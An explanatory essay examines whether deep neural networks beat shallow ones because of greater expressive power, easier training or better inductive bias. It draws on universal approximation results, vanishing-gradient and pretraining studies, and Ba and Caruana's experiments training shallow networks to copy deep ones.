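# Are deep networks better because they are easier to train? The evidence for and against

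## What depth is, and three ways it could help

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes on examples until the function does a useful job, such as naming the object in a photograph. The weights are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before it. Deep learning is named after networks with many layers, which usually outperform networks with few. Researchers have disagreed for well over a decade about why. Perhaps many layers can express functions that few layers cannot, at least not at a reasonable size. Or perhaps few layers would often be enough, but current training methods happen to work better on deep networks.

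### Layers, depth and training

A layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and passes each result through a fixed non-linear function σ, the activation function. (A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone.) A network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

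Here $x$ is the input, each term of the sum is one unit, or neuron, and $m$ is the width. Training sets the numbers $w_j$, $b_j$ and $a_j$. A deeper network feeds the output of each hidden layer into the next:

$$f(x) = W_L\,\sigma\big(W_{L-1}\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W_1x+b_1)\cdots)+b_{L-1}\big)+b_L$$

The depth $L$ is the number of successive layers of weights between input and output, so a shallow network, meaning one with a single hidden layer, has depth 2. *Deep learning theory lecture notes* (Telgarsky, 2021) also calls this a 2-layer network, but *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) counts only hidden layers and calls it a 1-layer network.

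Without σ, the matrices would multiply together into a single matrix, and a network of any depth would compute only a linear function. With σ, even going from depth 1 to depth 2 lets a network compute functions it couldn't before. Mukherjee and Talukdar illustrate this with XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A single threshold unit divides the plane with one straight line, and no straight line separates the two "1" cases from the two "0" cases. Two hidden units are enough to compute XOR. One computes OR, the other computes NAND (true unless both inputs are 1), and the output unit checks that both are true. Everyone agrees that one hidden layer adds power, so the debate is about the layers after it.

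Training starts with random weights and a set of examples with known answers. The training loss measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers on average. Gradient descent repeatedly computes which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest and moves the weights in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of each step. Test error is the error on examples not used in training, and it is usually the number people care about.

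### What one hidden layer can already express

In 1989 the mathematician George Cybenko proved the best-known universal approximation theorem. It states that for any continuous function $g$ of $d$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε above zero, some network with one hidden layer stays within ε of $g$ at every input. The theorem assumes that σ is continuous and tends to 0 as its input goes to −∞ and to 1 as its input goes to +∞. By 1993, as Mukherjee and Talukdar recount, Leshno and colleagues had shown that any continuous σ works unless it is a polynomial. A shallow network with enough units can therefore always approximate the function that a given deep network computes.

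With one input, a simple construction in Telgarsky's notes shows how many units are enough. Suppose the slope of $g$ never exceeds ρ, and the interval is covered by a grid with spacing ε/ρ. Each grid point gets a unit that switches from 0 to 1 there, weighted by the amount $g$ has changed since the previous grid point. The sum of these units is a staircase that agrees with $g$ at each grid point. Between grid points $g$ can move by at most ρ × ε/ρ = ε, so the error never exceeds ε. The staircase has about ρ/ε steps, so about 100 units are enough for a slope of at most 10 and a tolerance of 0.1.

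This construction becomes impractical with more inputs. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Bernstein worked through the version with $d$ inputs, which replaces the steps with boxes and uses a second hidden layer to build them. It needs about $(ρ/ε)^d$ boxes. With the same slope and tolerance, going from one input to ten raises the count from 100 units to 10²⁰ boxes. A colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs.

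That count is for the worst case, in which we know only a limit on the target's slope. Some targets need far fewer units. In 1993 Andrew Barron identified a class of functions, roughly those without too much fast oscillation, that a shallow network with $m$ units can approximate with an error that shrinks like 1/√m. This exponent does not get worse as the number of inputs grows. We can't use Cybenko's theorem to determine which kind of target a practical task involves.

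It also doesn't help with finding the weights, a limitation that *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes along with the lack of a unit count. Researchers can "compile" an algorithm directly into a network's weights, which shows that good weights exist, but according to *Mind The Gap* (2025), ordinary training fails to find such solutions even for relatively simple problems. Bernstein pointed out that polynomials and, in a sense, Python programs are universal approximators too, but that installing Python does not solve machine learning.

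### Three parts of test error

Suppose you train a shallow network on a million labelled examples and it gets 86% of the test examples right, while a deeper network trained on the same data gets 91%. Ba and Caruana (2013) opened *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* with this puzzle and listed possible causes. The deep network may have more parameters, or it may express more complex functions with the same number of parameters. It may have a better bias, meaning it leans towards more useful functions. The advantage may come from convolution (layers that apply the same small filter across the whole image). Or current learning algorithms and regularisation methods (which stop a network from fitting noise) may work better on deep networks.

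A short piece of bookkeeping puts this list in order. Write $R(f)$ for the average loss of a network $f$ over all the examples it might ever meet, which test error estimates, and $\hat R(f)$ for its average loss on the training set. Let $\hat f$ be the network that training returns, and $\bar f$ a reference network of the same architecture, say the best one that the architecture can express. Then, as Telgarsky sets it out,

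$$R(\hat f) = \underbrace{R(\bar f)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{\hat R(\hat f)-\hat R(\bar f)}_{\text{optimisation}} + \underbrace{\big[R(\hat f)-\hat R(\hat f)\big]+\big[\hat R(\bar f)-R(\bar f)\big]}_{\text{generalisation}}$$

This is exact, because every term except $R(\hat f)$ cancels. Suppose the best network of some architecture would get 5% of examples wrong, both in the training set and outside it, while the trained network gets 8% of the training set and 12% of new examples wrong. The 12% then consists of 5 points of approximation error, 3 of optimisation error and 4 of generalisation error.

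Depth could shrink any of these parts, and each possibility is a different explanation of its success.

If depth lowers the approximation part, the explanation is representational power. *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (Poggio, Banburski and Liao, 2019) gives the example of a function that combines eight variables in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on up a tree. For $n$ variables and pairwise functions with $m$ continuous derivatives, a deep network whose layers follow the tree needs on the order of $(n-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/m}$ units to approximate the function to within an error of $\varepsilon$. A shallow network is guaranteed to reach the same accuracy with on the order of $\varepsilon^{-n/m}$ units. With $n=8$, $m=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants, the counts are 700 and 100 million. The shallow figure is the best possible for smooth functions in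 general, but Poggio and colleagues only call it natural to assume that tree-shaped functions need as many units.

Depth might instead lower the optimisation part. The shallow network would have good weights available, but gradient descent would get nearer to the best weights when the network is deep. Or depth might lower the generalisation part. Many settings of the weights fit the same training set, and a deep architecture may make training more likely to find one that also does well on new examples. Such a preference is called an inductive bias.

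Theorists often work with a cruder version of the split. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, replace the generalisation part with the largest gap between $R$ and $\hat R$ for any network in the class, which gives an upper bound on the error instead of an equation. In this kind of analysis a bigger network lowers the approximation error but raises the generalisation error, a trade-off that *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) spells out. But for large networks the worst-case gap is often so large that the bound is useless, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) concludes that generalisation also depends on how one trains the model and which solutions that training tends to find. The exact equation can reflect this tendency because it contains the particular network that training returned, whereas the bound uses a worst case over all networks.

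Easier training and better bias are not entirely separate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats why gradient methods find useful solutions and which solutions they favour as a single question. Theory is also more developed for power than for training or bias. Depth separations, which concern power, prove that a small deep network can represent some function that a shallower network would have to be very large to represent. In slides from winter 2026, a University of Washington lecturer called the corresponding problem for optimisation and generalisation "widely open".

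### A strong claim and a weak one

Ba and Caruana suggested at the end of their paper that deep learning may work well partly because deep architectures are well suited to current training procedures. They wrote that depth "may make learning easier, but may not always be essential". The claim that depth makes learning easier has two possible readings.

The claim that deep networks are better because they are easier to train has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, depth adds no power that the task needs. A shallow network of similar size could express an equally good function. The deep network performs better only because today's algorithms cannot find the right weights for the shallow one, and a better algorithm would close the gap. In the weak form, depth makes training easier but may also add power.

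The strong and weak forms need different evidence. A single practical task that no shallow network of reasonable size could handle would refute the strong form for that task, but would not affect the weak form. A depth separation for a specially built function does not by itself refute the strong form, which is about the functions needed for practical tasks, and those may be less demanding. Supporting the weak form requires a comparison in which both networks have the same power and the deeper one still trains better.

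Neither form of the claim is obvious. When Bernstein asked the class for advantages of width, one answer was easier training, and Bernstein agreed, because a plain network of 50 layers is very difficult to train. More layers therefore don't always help, so the claim has to be about the depths and designs that people actually get to work.

### Evidence that could decide between them

Test error alone cannot separate the explanations, so an experiment has to report training loss too. If the shallow network fits its training set as well as the deep one but does worse on new examples, optimisation is not the cause. Inductive bias is then the most likely explanation, though the shallow network may still lack power, because a wide network can memorise a training set without being able to approximate the right function elsewhere. If the shallow network's training loss is higher, either it lacks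 power or training did not find good enough weights. Ba and Caruana found that their shallow networks, trained on the original labels, began to overfit before they had learned functions as accurate as the deep networks'. They attributed this to "the learning and regularization procedures" together, so their version of the claim is partly about generalisation.

The networks also need equal parameter counts, which equal width does not ensure. By the formula in Jiao and colleagues, a network with $d$ inputs, one output, depth $L$ and width $W$ has $(L-2)W^2 + LW + Wd + 1$ parameters. With 100 inputs and width 100, a network of depth 5 has 40,501 parameters and one of depth 2 has 10,201. The shallow network needs about 397 units to match the deep one. At equal width, the deep network would have about four times the parameters, so a difference in results could not be attributed to depth alone.

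A cleaner way to test the weak form is to add depth where it cannot add power. Ba and Caruana did this to speed up their wide shallow networks, which took weeks to train. They put a narrow layer without σ between the input and the hidden layer, replacing one large weight matrix with a product of two thin ones. The single matrix can express anything the product can, yet the networks with the extra layer learned dramatically faster. This suggests that depth helps training, but the thin matrices also hold far fewer weights, which alone could explain the speedup.

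*Supervised Deep Multimodal Matrix Factorization for Interpretable Brain Network Analysis* (2026) compares two ways of storing a matrix in its classifier, either whole or as a product of three matrices. Both have the same expressive power in principle, but the product did consistently better. The paper takes this as direct evidence that depth helps optimisation. If the improvement is in classification accuracy, however, it may have another cause, because writing a matrix as a product can also change which solution gradient descent reaches when several fit the training data. A lower training loss would suggest that depth helped optimisation, while better accuracy at the same training loss would suggest inductive bias.

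Then there is the question of what to make of a shallow network that succeeds, and of one that fails. If someone trains a shallow network that matches a deep one, its weights exist and anyone can check them. That settles the matter of power for that task and that size. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, call such a success an existence proof. Ba and Caruana relied on the same logic when they trained shallow networks to copy the outputs of deep ones: if the copy is faithful and no larger, the function did not need depth. (It does not follow that training on the original labels would have found those weights. In their experiments it did not.)

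A failure is much harder to interpret, because it could mean that no good weights exist or that training missed them. Training might miss them because of the learning rate, for example, since a rate that works well for a deep network may work badly for a wide shallow one. Urban and colleagues anticipated this objection to a negative result, so they used an automatic search to choose the learning rate, the scale of the initial weights and the layer widths separately for each kind of network. That makes bad training a less likely explanation, but ruling it out requires a proof that covers every possible setting of the weights.

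When deep networks do worse than shallow ones, the reason can be unclear too. *Representational Capacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) trained shallow networks on data that some deep network fits perfectly, and deep networks on data that some shallow network fits perfectly. The shallow networks reached lower error on every problem and with every optimiser, and their lead was greatest with the optimiser that performed best. This seems to count against both the idea that deep networks are more powerful and the idea that they are easier to train, but the paper concedes that the deep networks might still have had greater power in a form that is difficult to exploit with numerical methods.

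## 2006 to 2013: deep networks seen as more powerful but harder to train

When Ba and Caruana suggested that depth makes learning easier, they went against the usual view among deep network researchers, which was that depth makes networks more expressive but harder to train. Bengio and LeCun (2007) wrote in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* that the vast majority of neural network research had kept to one hidden layer because networks with more than two or three layers were so difficult to train. Studies that did try more layers often found that the deeper networks performed no better, or worse. The exception was convolutional networks, which trained well with five to seven layers, though nobody had a definitive explanation.

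### The argument from circuits

The case for depth came from the theory of Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that work on 0s and 1s. The standard example is parity, a function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its input bits are 1. Bengio and LeCun compared several circuits that compute it. One combines the bits in pairs with XOR gates, then combines the results in pairs, until one bit is left. For 32 bits this takes 31 gates in five layers.

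If the circuit is limited to two layers, with AND gates feeding one OR gate (and NOT allowed on the inputs), each AND gate must check every bit. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so a gate that ignored one would accept patterns with an even number of 1s as well as patterns with an odd number. Each AND gate therefore accepts only one pattern, and the circuit needs one for each of the $2^{N-1}$ patterns of $N$ bits with an odd number of 1s, or about 2.1 billion AND gates for 32 bits.

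Parity only shows that two layers of such gates can be too few. Johan Håstad proved in 1987 that for every depth $k$, some functions need exponentially many gates at depth $k$ but only a number proportional to the number of inputs at depth $k+1$. Bengio and LeCun concluded that most functions with a compact deep representation would need a very large shallow one. The theorem supports a weaker claim, that some such functions exist at each depth. Bengio and LeCun also argued that a function that needs exponentially many elements may need an impractical number of training examples, so their case for depth was partly about generalisation.

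A more basic problem is that neural networks are made of units that add up their inputs, not AND and OR gates, and adding makes parity easy. A shallow network can compute the parity of 32 bits with 32 hidden threshold units, instead of two billion AND gates. Hidden unit $i$ switches on if at least $i$ of the bits are 1, and Bengio and LeCun pointed out that a single output unit can then compute the parity. They used output weights that double in size from one unit to the next, but alternating weights of +1 and −1 also work: three 1s in the input give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0.

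Researchers knew about this gap. A blog post, *A Deep Belief Net Learning Problem*, called the parity result "strongly suggestive" for the networks used in learning but said it didn't quite prove that they need depth. *On the Representational Efficiency of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, by Martens, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, later showed that another shallow model can efficiently compute any function that depends only on the number of 1s in its input, including parity. It also gave a relatively simple probability distribution that this model cannot represent efficiently unless its weights are enormous, so there was still a case for depth, but it rested on a different example. Most depth separations for the networks people actually train were proved between 2015 and 2017. The circuit results therefore measured the power of a different kind of machine, and they left open whether recognising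 speech or images is anything like computing the functions in the proofs.

### Why power was expected to make training harder

*Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (Bengio, 2012) explained why the source of deep networks' extra power was also supposed to make them harder to train. A deep network reuses its low-level features in many higher-level ones, much as a program calls the same subroutine from many places. This reuse gives the network its extra power, but it also makes weights at all levels interact, so the loss is a much more complicated function of the weights. *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) described a related difficulty. Training has to fit the lower layers to what the upper layers will eventually need, while also fitting the upper layers to what the lower layers will eventually provide.

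Bengio's "Deeper Harder Hypothesis" was that local minima, settings of the weights that no small change improves, are a bigger problem for gradient descent in deeper networks. Bengio defined these minima by the expected error on new examples, and noted that a deep network could have a small training error even when its lower layers were badly trained, because the top few layers had enough capacity to fit the training set. Some of this "optimisation difficulty" is therefore generalisation error in the three-part split of test error.

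### Vanishing gradients

One cause of trouble is easier to pin down. Gradient descent needs to know how the loss depends on each weight, and backpropagation works this out from the output backwards, one layer at a time. In the notation of Fleuret, in *Parameter initialization*, a set of lecture slides, one step back is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x^{(l)}} = \big(W^{(l+1)}\big)^{\top}\left(\sigma'\big(s^{(l+1)}\big)\odot\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x^{(l+1)}}\right)$$

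Here $\ell$ is the loss, $x^{(l)}$ is the output of layer $l$, $s^{(l+1)}$ is the input to the next layer's activation function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each step backward through the network multiplies the gradient by a layer's weights and by the slope of its activation function.

The logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, was a common activation function at the time. Its slope is never more than 1/4, so in a network with one unit per layer and every weight equal to 1, each layer multiplies the signal by at most 0.25. Less than a thousandth of the signal is left after five layers, and less than a millionth after ten. With weights of 6 and the same slope of 1/4, the factor would be 1.5 and the signal would grow 58-fold over ten layers. The signal stays at a usable size only if the factors are close to 1.

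Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, worked out the factor by which each layer multiplies the variance of the signal, for wide layers with random starting weights. If each layer has $n$ units and the activation function is close to a straight line of slope 1 near zero, as tanh is (a similar S-shaped curve, from −1 to 1), the factor is $n\,\mathrm{Var}(W)$, where $\mathrm{Var}(W)$ is the variance of the weights. Weights were usually drawn uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives a variance of $1/(3n)$, so the factor was 1/3. Five layers therefore reduce the variance of the signal to 1/243 of its original value, and its typical size to about 6%.

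Their remedy was to choose the starting weights so that the factor is about 1. Where a layer has $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, the forward signal keeps its variance if the weights have variance $1/n_{\text{in}}$, and the backward signal if they have variance $1/n_{\text{out}}$. Glorot and Bengio took a compromise:

$$\mathrm{Var}(W) = \frac{2}{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}}$$

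Under the old recipe, the gradients on the weights started out at about the same size in every layer, even though the backward signal was weakest in the early layers. The gradient on a weight is the backward signal multiplied by the activation from the layer below, and activations shrink on the way up just as the backward signal shrinks on the way down. A deeper network therefore starts with smaller weight gradients in every layer. The gradient sizes came to differ between layers only later in training.

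Glorot and Bengio tested the new starting weights on networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units. The most informative task used computer-generated images of one or two overlapping shapes, because the generator could supply new examples throughout training. With tanh units, the new weights cut the error from 27.2% to 15.6%. Networks with sigmoid units got 82.6% wrong. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the improvement for tanh was only from 1.76% to 1.64%. The two tanh networks were equally powerful, and overfitting is an unlikely explanation when the examples never run out, so the experiment with shapes did measure training. It also suggests that the difficulty was not inherent in depth. Glorot and Bengio tried one to five hidden layers on this task, and five was best for every kind of network except those with sigmoid units. Much deeper networks needed further remedies,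 above all residual connections, which were introduced in 2015.

### Did pretraining help optimisation?

The older remedy was pretraining, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2006. It trains one layer at a time, without labels. The first layer learns to produce an output from which the input can be reconstructed, the second layer does the same with the first layer's output, and so on. Ordinary training on the labels then starts from these weights instead of random ones. Bengio and LeCun reported that on MNIST, a network with one hidden layer of 800 units got 1.6% of test digits wrong and an ordinary three-layer network got 1.53% wrong, while Hinton's pretrained deep network got 0.95% wrong.

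The first explanation was about optimisation. In *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues wrote that gradient descent from random weights often seems to get stuck in poor solutions. Bengio and LeCun thought pretraining worked mostly by starting gradient descent near a better solution.

Erhan and colleagues tested this by training networks with one to five hidden layers on MNIST, with and without pretraining, and repeating the runs from as many as 400 random starting points. Without pretraining, test error rose beyond two hidden layers, and they could not effectively train networks with five. With pretraining, test error kept falling up to four hidden layers. Pretraining doesn't change what a network can express, so expressive power cannot explain the difference.

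If pretraining helps optimisation, pretrained networks should reach a lower training loss than networks without pretraining. They did when they had one hidden layer. When they had more, they ended at a higher training loss but had a lower test loss at any given training loss, which is how a prior (another name for an inductive bias) behaves. Pretraining also made networks with very small layers worse, as one would expect of a restriction on networks with no capacity to spare.

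Getting the size of the starting weights right was also not enough to match pretraining. Erhan and colleagues drew starting weights at random, with the same spread of values as the pretrained weights in each layer. With two hidden layers, the test error was 1.69%, compared with 1.77% for the usual random start and 1.37% for pretraining.

In an earlier experiment, Bengio and colleagues had limited the top hidden layer to 20 units so that it couldn't memorise the training set, and had still found a lower training error with pretraining. But they had stopped training early. When Erhan and colleagues repeated the experiment without early stopping, the pretrained networks had a higher training error than the networks without pretraining.

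These results seem to clearly favour the prior, but Erhan and colleagues found conflicting evidence when they trained on an almost unlimited supply of digits, made by distorting the MNIST ones. An ordinary prior matters less as data accumulates, yet the advantage of pretraining did not fade over 10 million examples. A pretrained network with one hidden layer also had a lower error on the examples it had trained on. To reconcile the two results, Erhan and colleagues proposed that the earliest stage of training steers the weights into a region that gradient descent never leaves. A good region improves generalisation when the training set is small, and lowers both training and test error when data is unlimited, because the two errors then converge.

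The same experiment includes a direct test of whether depth makes training easier. Without pretraining, networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units did worse than networks with one hidden layer of 2,000, even though the deep networks had more parameters (about 2.8 million, against 1.6 million). Since overfitting is unlikely with that much data, Erhan and colleagues concluded that deep networks are harder to optimise. For these networks, that contradicts even the weak form of the training-ease claim. But the experiment used the old method of setting starting weights, which Glorot and Bengio showed to be bad for deep networks, so the result may be due more to the starting weights than to depth.

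### Large shallow networks that fell short

Meanwhile speech recognition was making depth look indispensable. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, cut the share of words wrongly transcribed in a benchmark of phone calls from 27.4%, for the previous kind of system, to 18.5%. A follow-up by Seide, Li and colleagues (2011), *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, has the comparison that matters here, in which both networks have 45.1 million parameters:

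| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Parameters | Word error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,634 | 45.1 million | 22.4% |
| 7 | 2,048 | 45.1 million | 17.1% |
| 1 | about 16,000 | about 156 million | 22.1% |

(The last parameter count follows from the 429 inputs and 9,304 outputs.) Giving the shallow network more than three times as many parameters barely improved it. Seide and colleagues took this as evidence of the "modeling power" of the intermediate layers, which they called critical.

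This result is strong evidence that depth helped, but not that it helped by making the networks more powerful. Word error is measured on test data, so it can't show by itself whether the deeper networks did better because they were more powerful or because they trained better. The training method also helped some depths more than others. All the networks in the table were pretrained, and Seide and colleagues found that pretraining made little difference with one hidden layer, helped most with two, and helped less as they added more. They got better results still with a supervised version of pretraining, which trains a network with one hidden layer on the labels for a single pass through the data, inserts another hidden layer below a new output layer, trains the whole network again, and repeats this for each added layer. Bengio and LeCun had reported worse results from supervised layer-by-layer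 training than from the unsupervised kind, so the best way to train a deep network was far from settled.

Dauphin and Bengio (2013), in *Big Neural Networks Waste Capacity*, looked at training error instead. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 to 15,000 sigmoid units on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, with each photograph reduced to a standard set of visual features. They used no regularisation and chose the learning rate that gave the lowest training error. Training error fell as the networks grew, but each added unit removed fewer errors than the last. The number of errors removed per added unit fell by a factor of ten between 1,000 and 2,000 units, and was below one beyond 5,000 units.

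Each new unit should be able to correct at least one error, since it could in principle act as a template for a single misclassified photograph. If so, better weights existed, and gradient descent did not find them in each network's 300 passes through the data. Dauphin and Bengio blamed gradient descent, but they tried only two learning rates, and longer training might have narrowed the gap.

Dauphin and Bengio's result about training weakens Seide and colleagues' argument that deep networks are more powerful. If gradient descent wastes most of the units in a very wide layer, the network with 16,000 units may have done badly because most of its units were wasted. Dauphin and Bengio did not conclude that depth would help, however. They had not varied depth, and they expected the problem to get worse in deeper networks.

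## 2013 and 2014: shallow networks trained to copy deep ones

When a shallow network performs poorly, there may be better weights that training didn't find. Ba and Caruana looked for such weights by training a deep network as usual and then training a shallow network to copy its outputs.

Caruana and two colleagues had introduced this kind of mimic training in 2006 and called it model compression. They trained a single neural network to copy an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. The network was often as accurate as the ensemble with a thousandth of the parameters. The student can train on unlabeled data because the teacher can label any input.

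Ba and Caruana became more cautious as they revised the paper. In the first version, from December 2013, they covered only speech recognition and wrote that there "probably exist better algorithms" for training shallow networks. In the final version, for the 2014 NIPS conference, they added image recognition and wrote only that it may be possible to devise such algorithms. They also added a better inductive bias to their list of possible causes of depth's advantage, the cause their experiments do least to rule out.

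### Why copy logits instead of labels

The last layer of a classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_N$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training on labels pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1. Ba and Caruana skipped the probabilities and trained the student to match the teacher's logits, with a squared-error loss:

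$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big\|g(x^{(t)})-v^{(t)}\big\|^2$$

Here $g(x^{(t)})$ is the student's list of logits for example $t$, $v^{(t)}$ is the teacher's list, and $n$ is the number of examples.

A label that picks one of 183 classes carries at most 7.5 bits. The teacher's logits also show how the wrong answers rank, and by how much. In an example from the paper, the teacher's logits for three classes are 10, 20 and 30, which give probabilities of about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.99995. Suppose the student swaps the first two logits. If it learns from the probabilities with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient on each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. That difference is less than 0.00005, so training barely corrects the mistake. With squared error on the logits, the gradient is 10. Ba and Caruana also tried two losses based on probabilities, and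 matching logits worked better than either.

Their second argument is less convincing. They thought the student would learn more about the teacher if it had to distinguish logits of −10, 0 and 10 from logits of 10, 20 and 30, which give the same probabilities. But adding a constant to every logit never changes a prediction, and the teacher's training loss doesn't determine that constant.

The constant drops out in the more general method of Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, which gave mimic training its other name, distillation. They divide the logits of both networks by a "temperature" τ before applying softmax, which makes the probabilities more even. The gradient on the student's logit $z_i$ is then $(q_i-p_i)/\tau$, where $q_i$ is the student's probability and $p_i$ the teacher's. When τ is large, $e^{z/\tau}$ is close to $1+z/\tau$. If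 the logits of each network also average zero, the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{N\tau^2}\,(z_i-v_i)$$

That is the gradient of the squared error on logits, up to a constant factor, so matching logits is distillation at a very high temperature. At lower temperatures, classes to which the teacher assigns very low probability have little effect on the student's training. Hinton and colleagues found that this helped when the student was very small.

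They also showed how much a student can learn from the teacher's outputs for wrong answers. They removed every 3 from the images used to train a student on handwritten digits, so it saw only the teacher's outputs for other digits, some of which look a little like a 3. After they corrected one number, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

### The speech results

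TIMIT is a collection of recorded speech, with 462 speakers for training and 24 for the final test. Ba and Caruana cut the training recordings into 1.1 million overlapping slices of 25 milliseconds. The network takes a slice and its seven neighbours on each side as an input of 1,845 numbers. It classifies the slice into one of 183 classes, which are three stages for each of 61 speech sounds. The phone error rate measures how many speech sounds the system gets wrong.

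| Network | Learned from | Parameters | Phone error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, 8,000 units | Labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| Shallow, 50,000 units | Labels | 100 million | 23.0% |
| Shallow, 400,000 units | Labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| Deep, three hidden layers of 2,000 units | Labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| Deep, convolutional | Labels | 13 million | 19.5% |
| Ensemble of nine convolutional networks | Labels | 125 million | 18.5% |
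| Shallow, 8,000 units | Ensemble's logits | 12 million | 21.6% |
| Shallow, 400,000 units | Ensemble's logits | 180 million | 20.0% |

With labels, making the shallow network bigger achieved nothing, much as in the earlier experiments on phone calls. With the ensemble as teacher, a shallow network did as well as a deep one of the same listed size. (With only 24 test speakers, the 0.3 points between them are too few to call a win.)

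The cleanest comparison is between the two shallow networks with 400,000 units. One was trained on labels and the other was trained to copy deep networks. They had the same architecture and the same 1.1 million inputs, because Ba and Caruana had no unlabelled speech and reused the training set without its labels for the copying. The network trained to copy had an error 3.6 points lower. Expressive power can't explain the difference, because the network trained on labels could have represented the same solution, but its training didn't find it.

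Ba and Caruana noted in a footnote that their whole procedure, including training the teacher, had used only the original training data. They argued that it should therefore be possible to train accurate shallow networks on that data with better algorithms. In a sense their procedure is already such an algorithm, but it requires training nine deep networks first, and they called it "awkward" themselves.

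The convolutional network was harder to match. The largest shallow copy had about 14 times as many parameters and still made slightly more errors. Ba and Caruana limited their claim that depth "may not always be essential" to cases where the number of parameters is fixed. The speech results support that claim for the plain deep network, but for the convolutional network they show only that a much larger shallow network can come close.

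To test whether shallow students had reached the limit of their capacity, Ba and Caruana trained students with 8,000 and 160,000 units on teachers of varying accuracy. More accurate teachers produced more accurate students at both sizes, so neither size had reached its limit, and they saw "little evidence that shallow models have limited capacity or representational power". Size still mattered, since the larger student was always more accurate than the smaller one given the same teacher.

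### The image results

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. Networks without convolution did badly on it at any depth, so Ba and Caruana gave the student a convolutional layer, followed by a pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, and a hidden layer of 30,000 units. Strictly speaking, the student therefore had more than one hidden layer.

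Trained on labels, the shallow network got 21.8% of the test photographs wrong. The same network got 15.1% wrong when it copied a single deep convolutional network, whose own error was 12.0%, and 14.2% wrong when it copied an ensemble of four, whose error was 11.0%. Ba and Caruana described the copies as comparable to deep convolutional networks, and two earlier deep convolutional networks did have similar error rates, 15.6% and 15.1%. One reviewer found the comparison "a bit misleading", since the student made noticeably more errors than its own teacher.

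The student was also much larger than the teacher, with about 70 million parameters. The paper's table lists about 35,000 for the teacher, but Urban and colleagues, including Caruana, later put the figure at 2.1 million. By the later count, the student was roughly 30 times as large.

For images, unlike speech, there were plenty of unlabelled examples, so the teacher labelled a million extra photographs from the collection that CIFAR-10 comes from. The students therefore learned from 21 times as many images as the network trained on labels, which may explain some of their improvement. The image experiment shows that a good teacher and more data help a network with few layers, but it provides little evidence about whether depth is needed at equal size, which Urban and colleagues later tested.

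### The extra linear layer

All these students had the narrow linear layer that sped up training. With $D$ inputs, $H$ hidden units and $k$ linear units, the layer replaces a weight matrix of $HD$ entries with the product of two matrices, $U$ and $V$, which together have $k(H+D)$ entries. The speech student with 400,000 hidden units had $k=250$, which cut the number of weights from 738 million to about 100 million. Ba and Caruana thought the full matrix trained slowly because many of its entries were highly correlated.

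During training, such a speech student has three successive layers of weights, so its depth is 3 rather than 2. Multiplying $U$ by $V$ afterwards gives an ordinary shallow network that computes exactly the same function. In their draft, Ba and Caruana described the network's power as similar with and without the extra layer. A reviewer objected that a bottleneck can only reduce that power, and suggested a sentence that they adopted almost word for word.

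The extra layer therefore helps with training but doesn't expand the range of functions the network can represent. The paper needed it to train the shallow networks in reasonable time, even though it made them deeper. Later work studied when added linear layers speed up training. The layer doesn't explain the benefit of copying, because the 400,000-unit network trained on labels had the same 250 linear units and still had an error of 23.6%.

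The linear layer also affects the parameter counts. The smaller speech student has 1,845 inputs, 250 linear units, 8,000 hidden units and 183 outputs, which gives about 3.9 million parameters, not the 12 million listed in the paper's table. If those sizes are right, the student matched a deep network three times its size, which makes the result stronger than it appears in the table.

### How faithful were the copies?

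Ba and Caruana argue that if a shallow student no larger than its deep teacher can mimic it "with high fidelity", the function learned by "that deep net" need not be deep. A reviewer had asked them to write "that" instead of "the" so that nobody would take this for a statement about deep networks in general. The reasoning is sound, but their students don't quite meet its condition. The smaller speech student had an error rate of 21.6%, compared with 18.5% for its teacher. Its accuracy matched that of the plain deep network, which was trained without a teacher.

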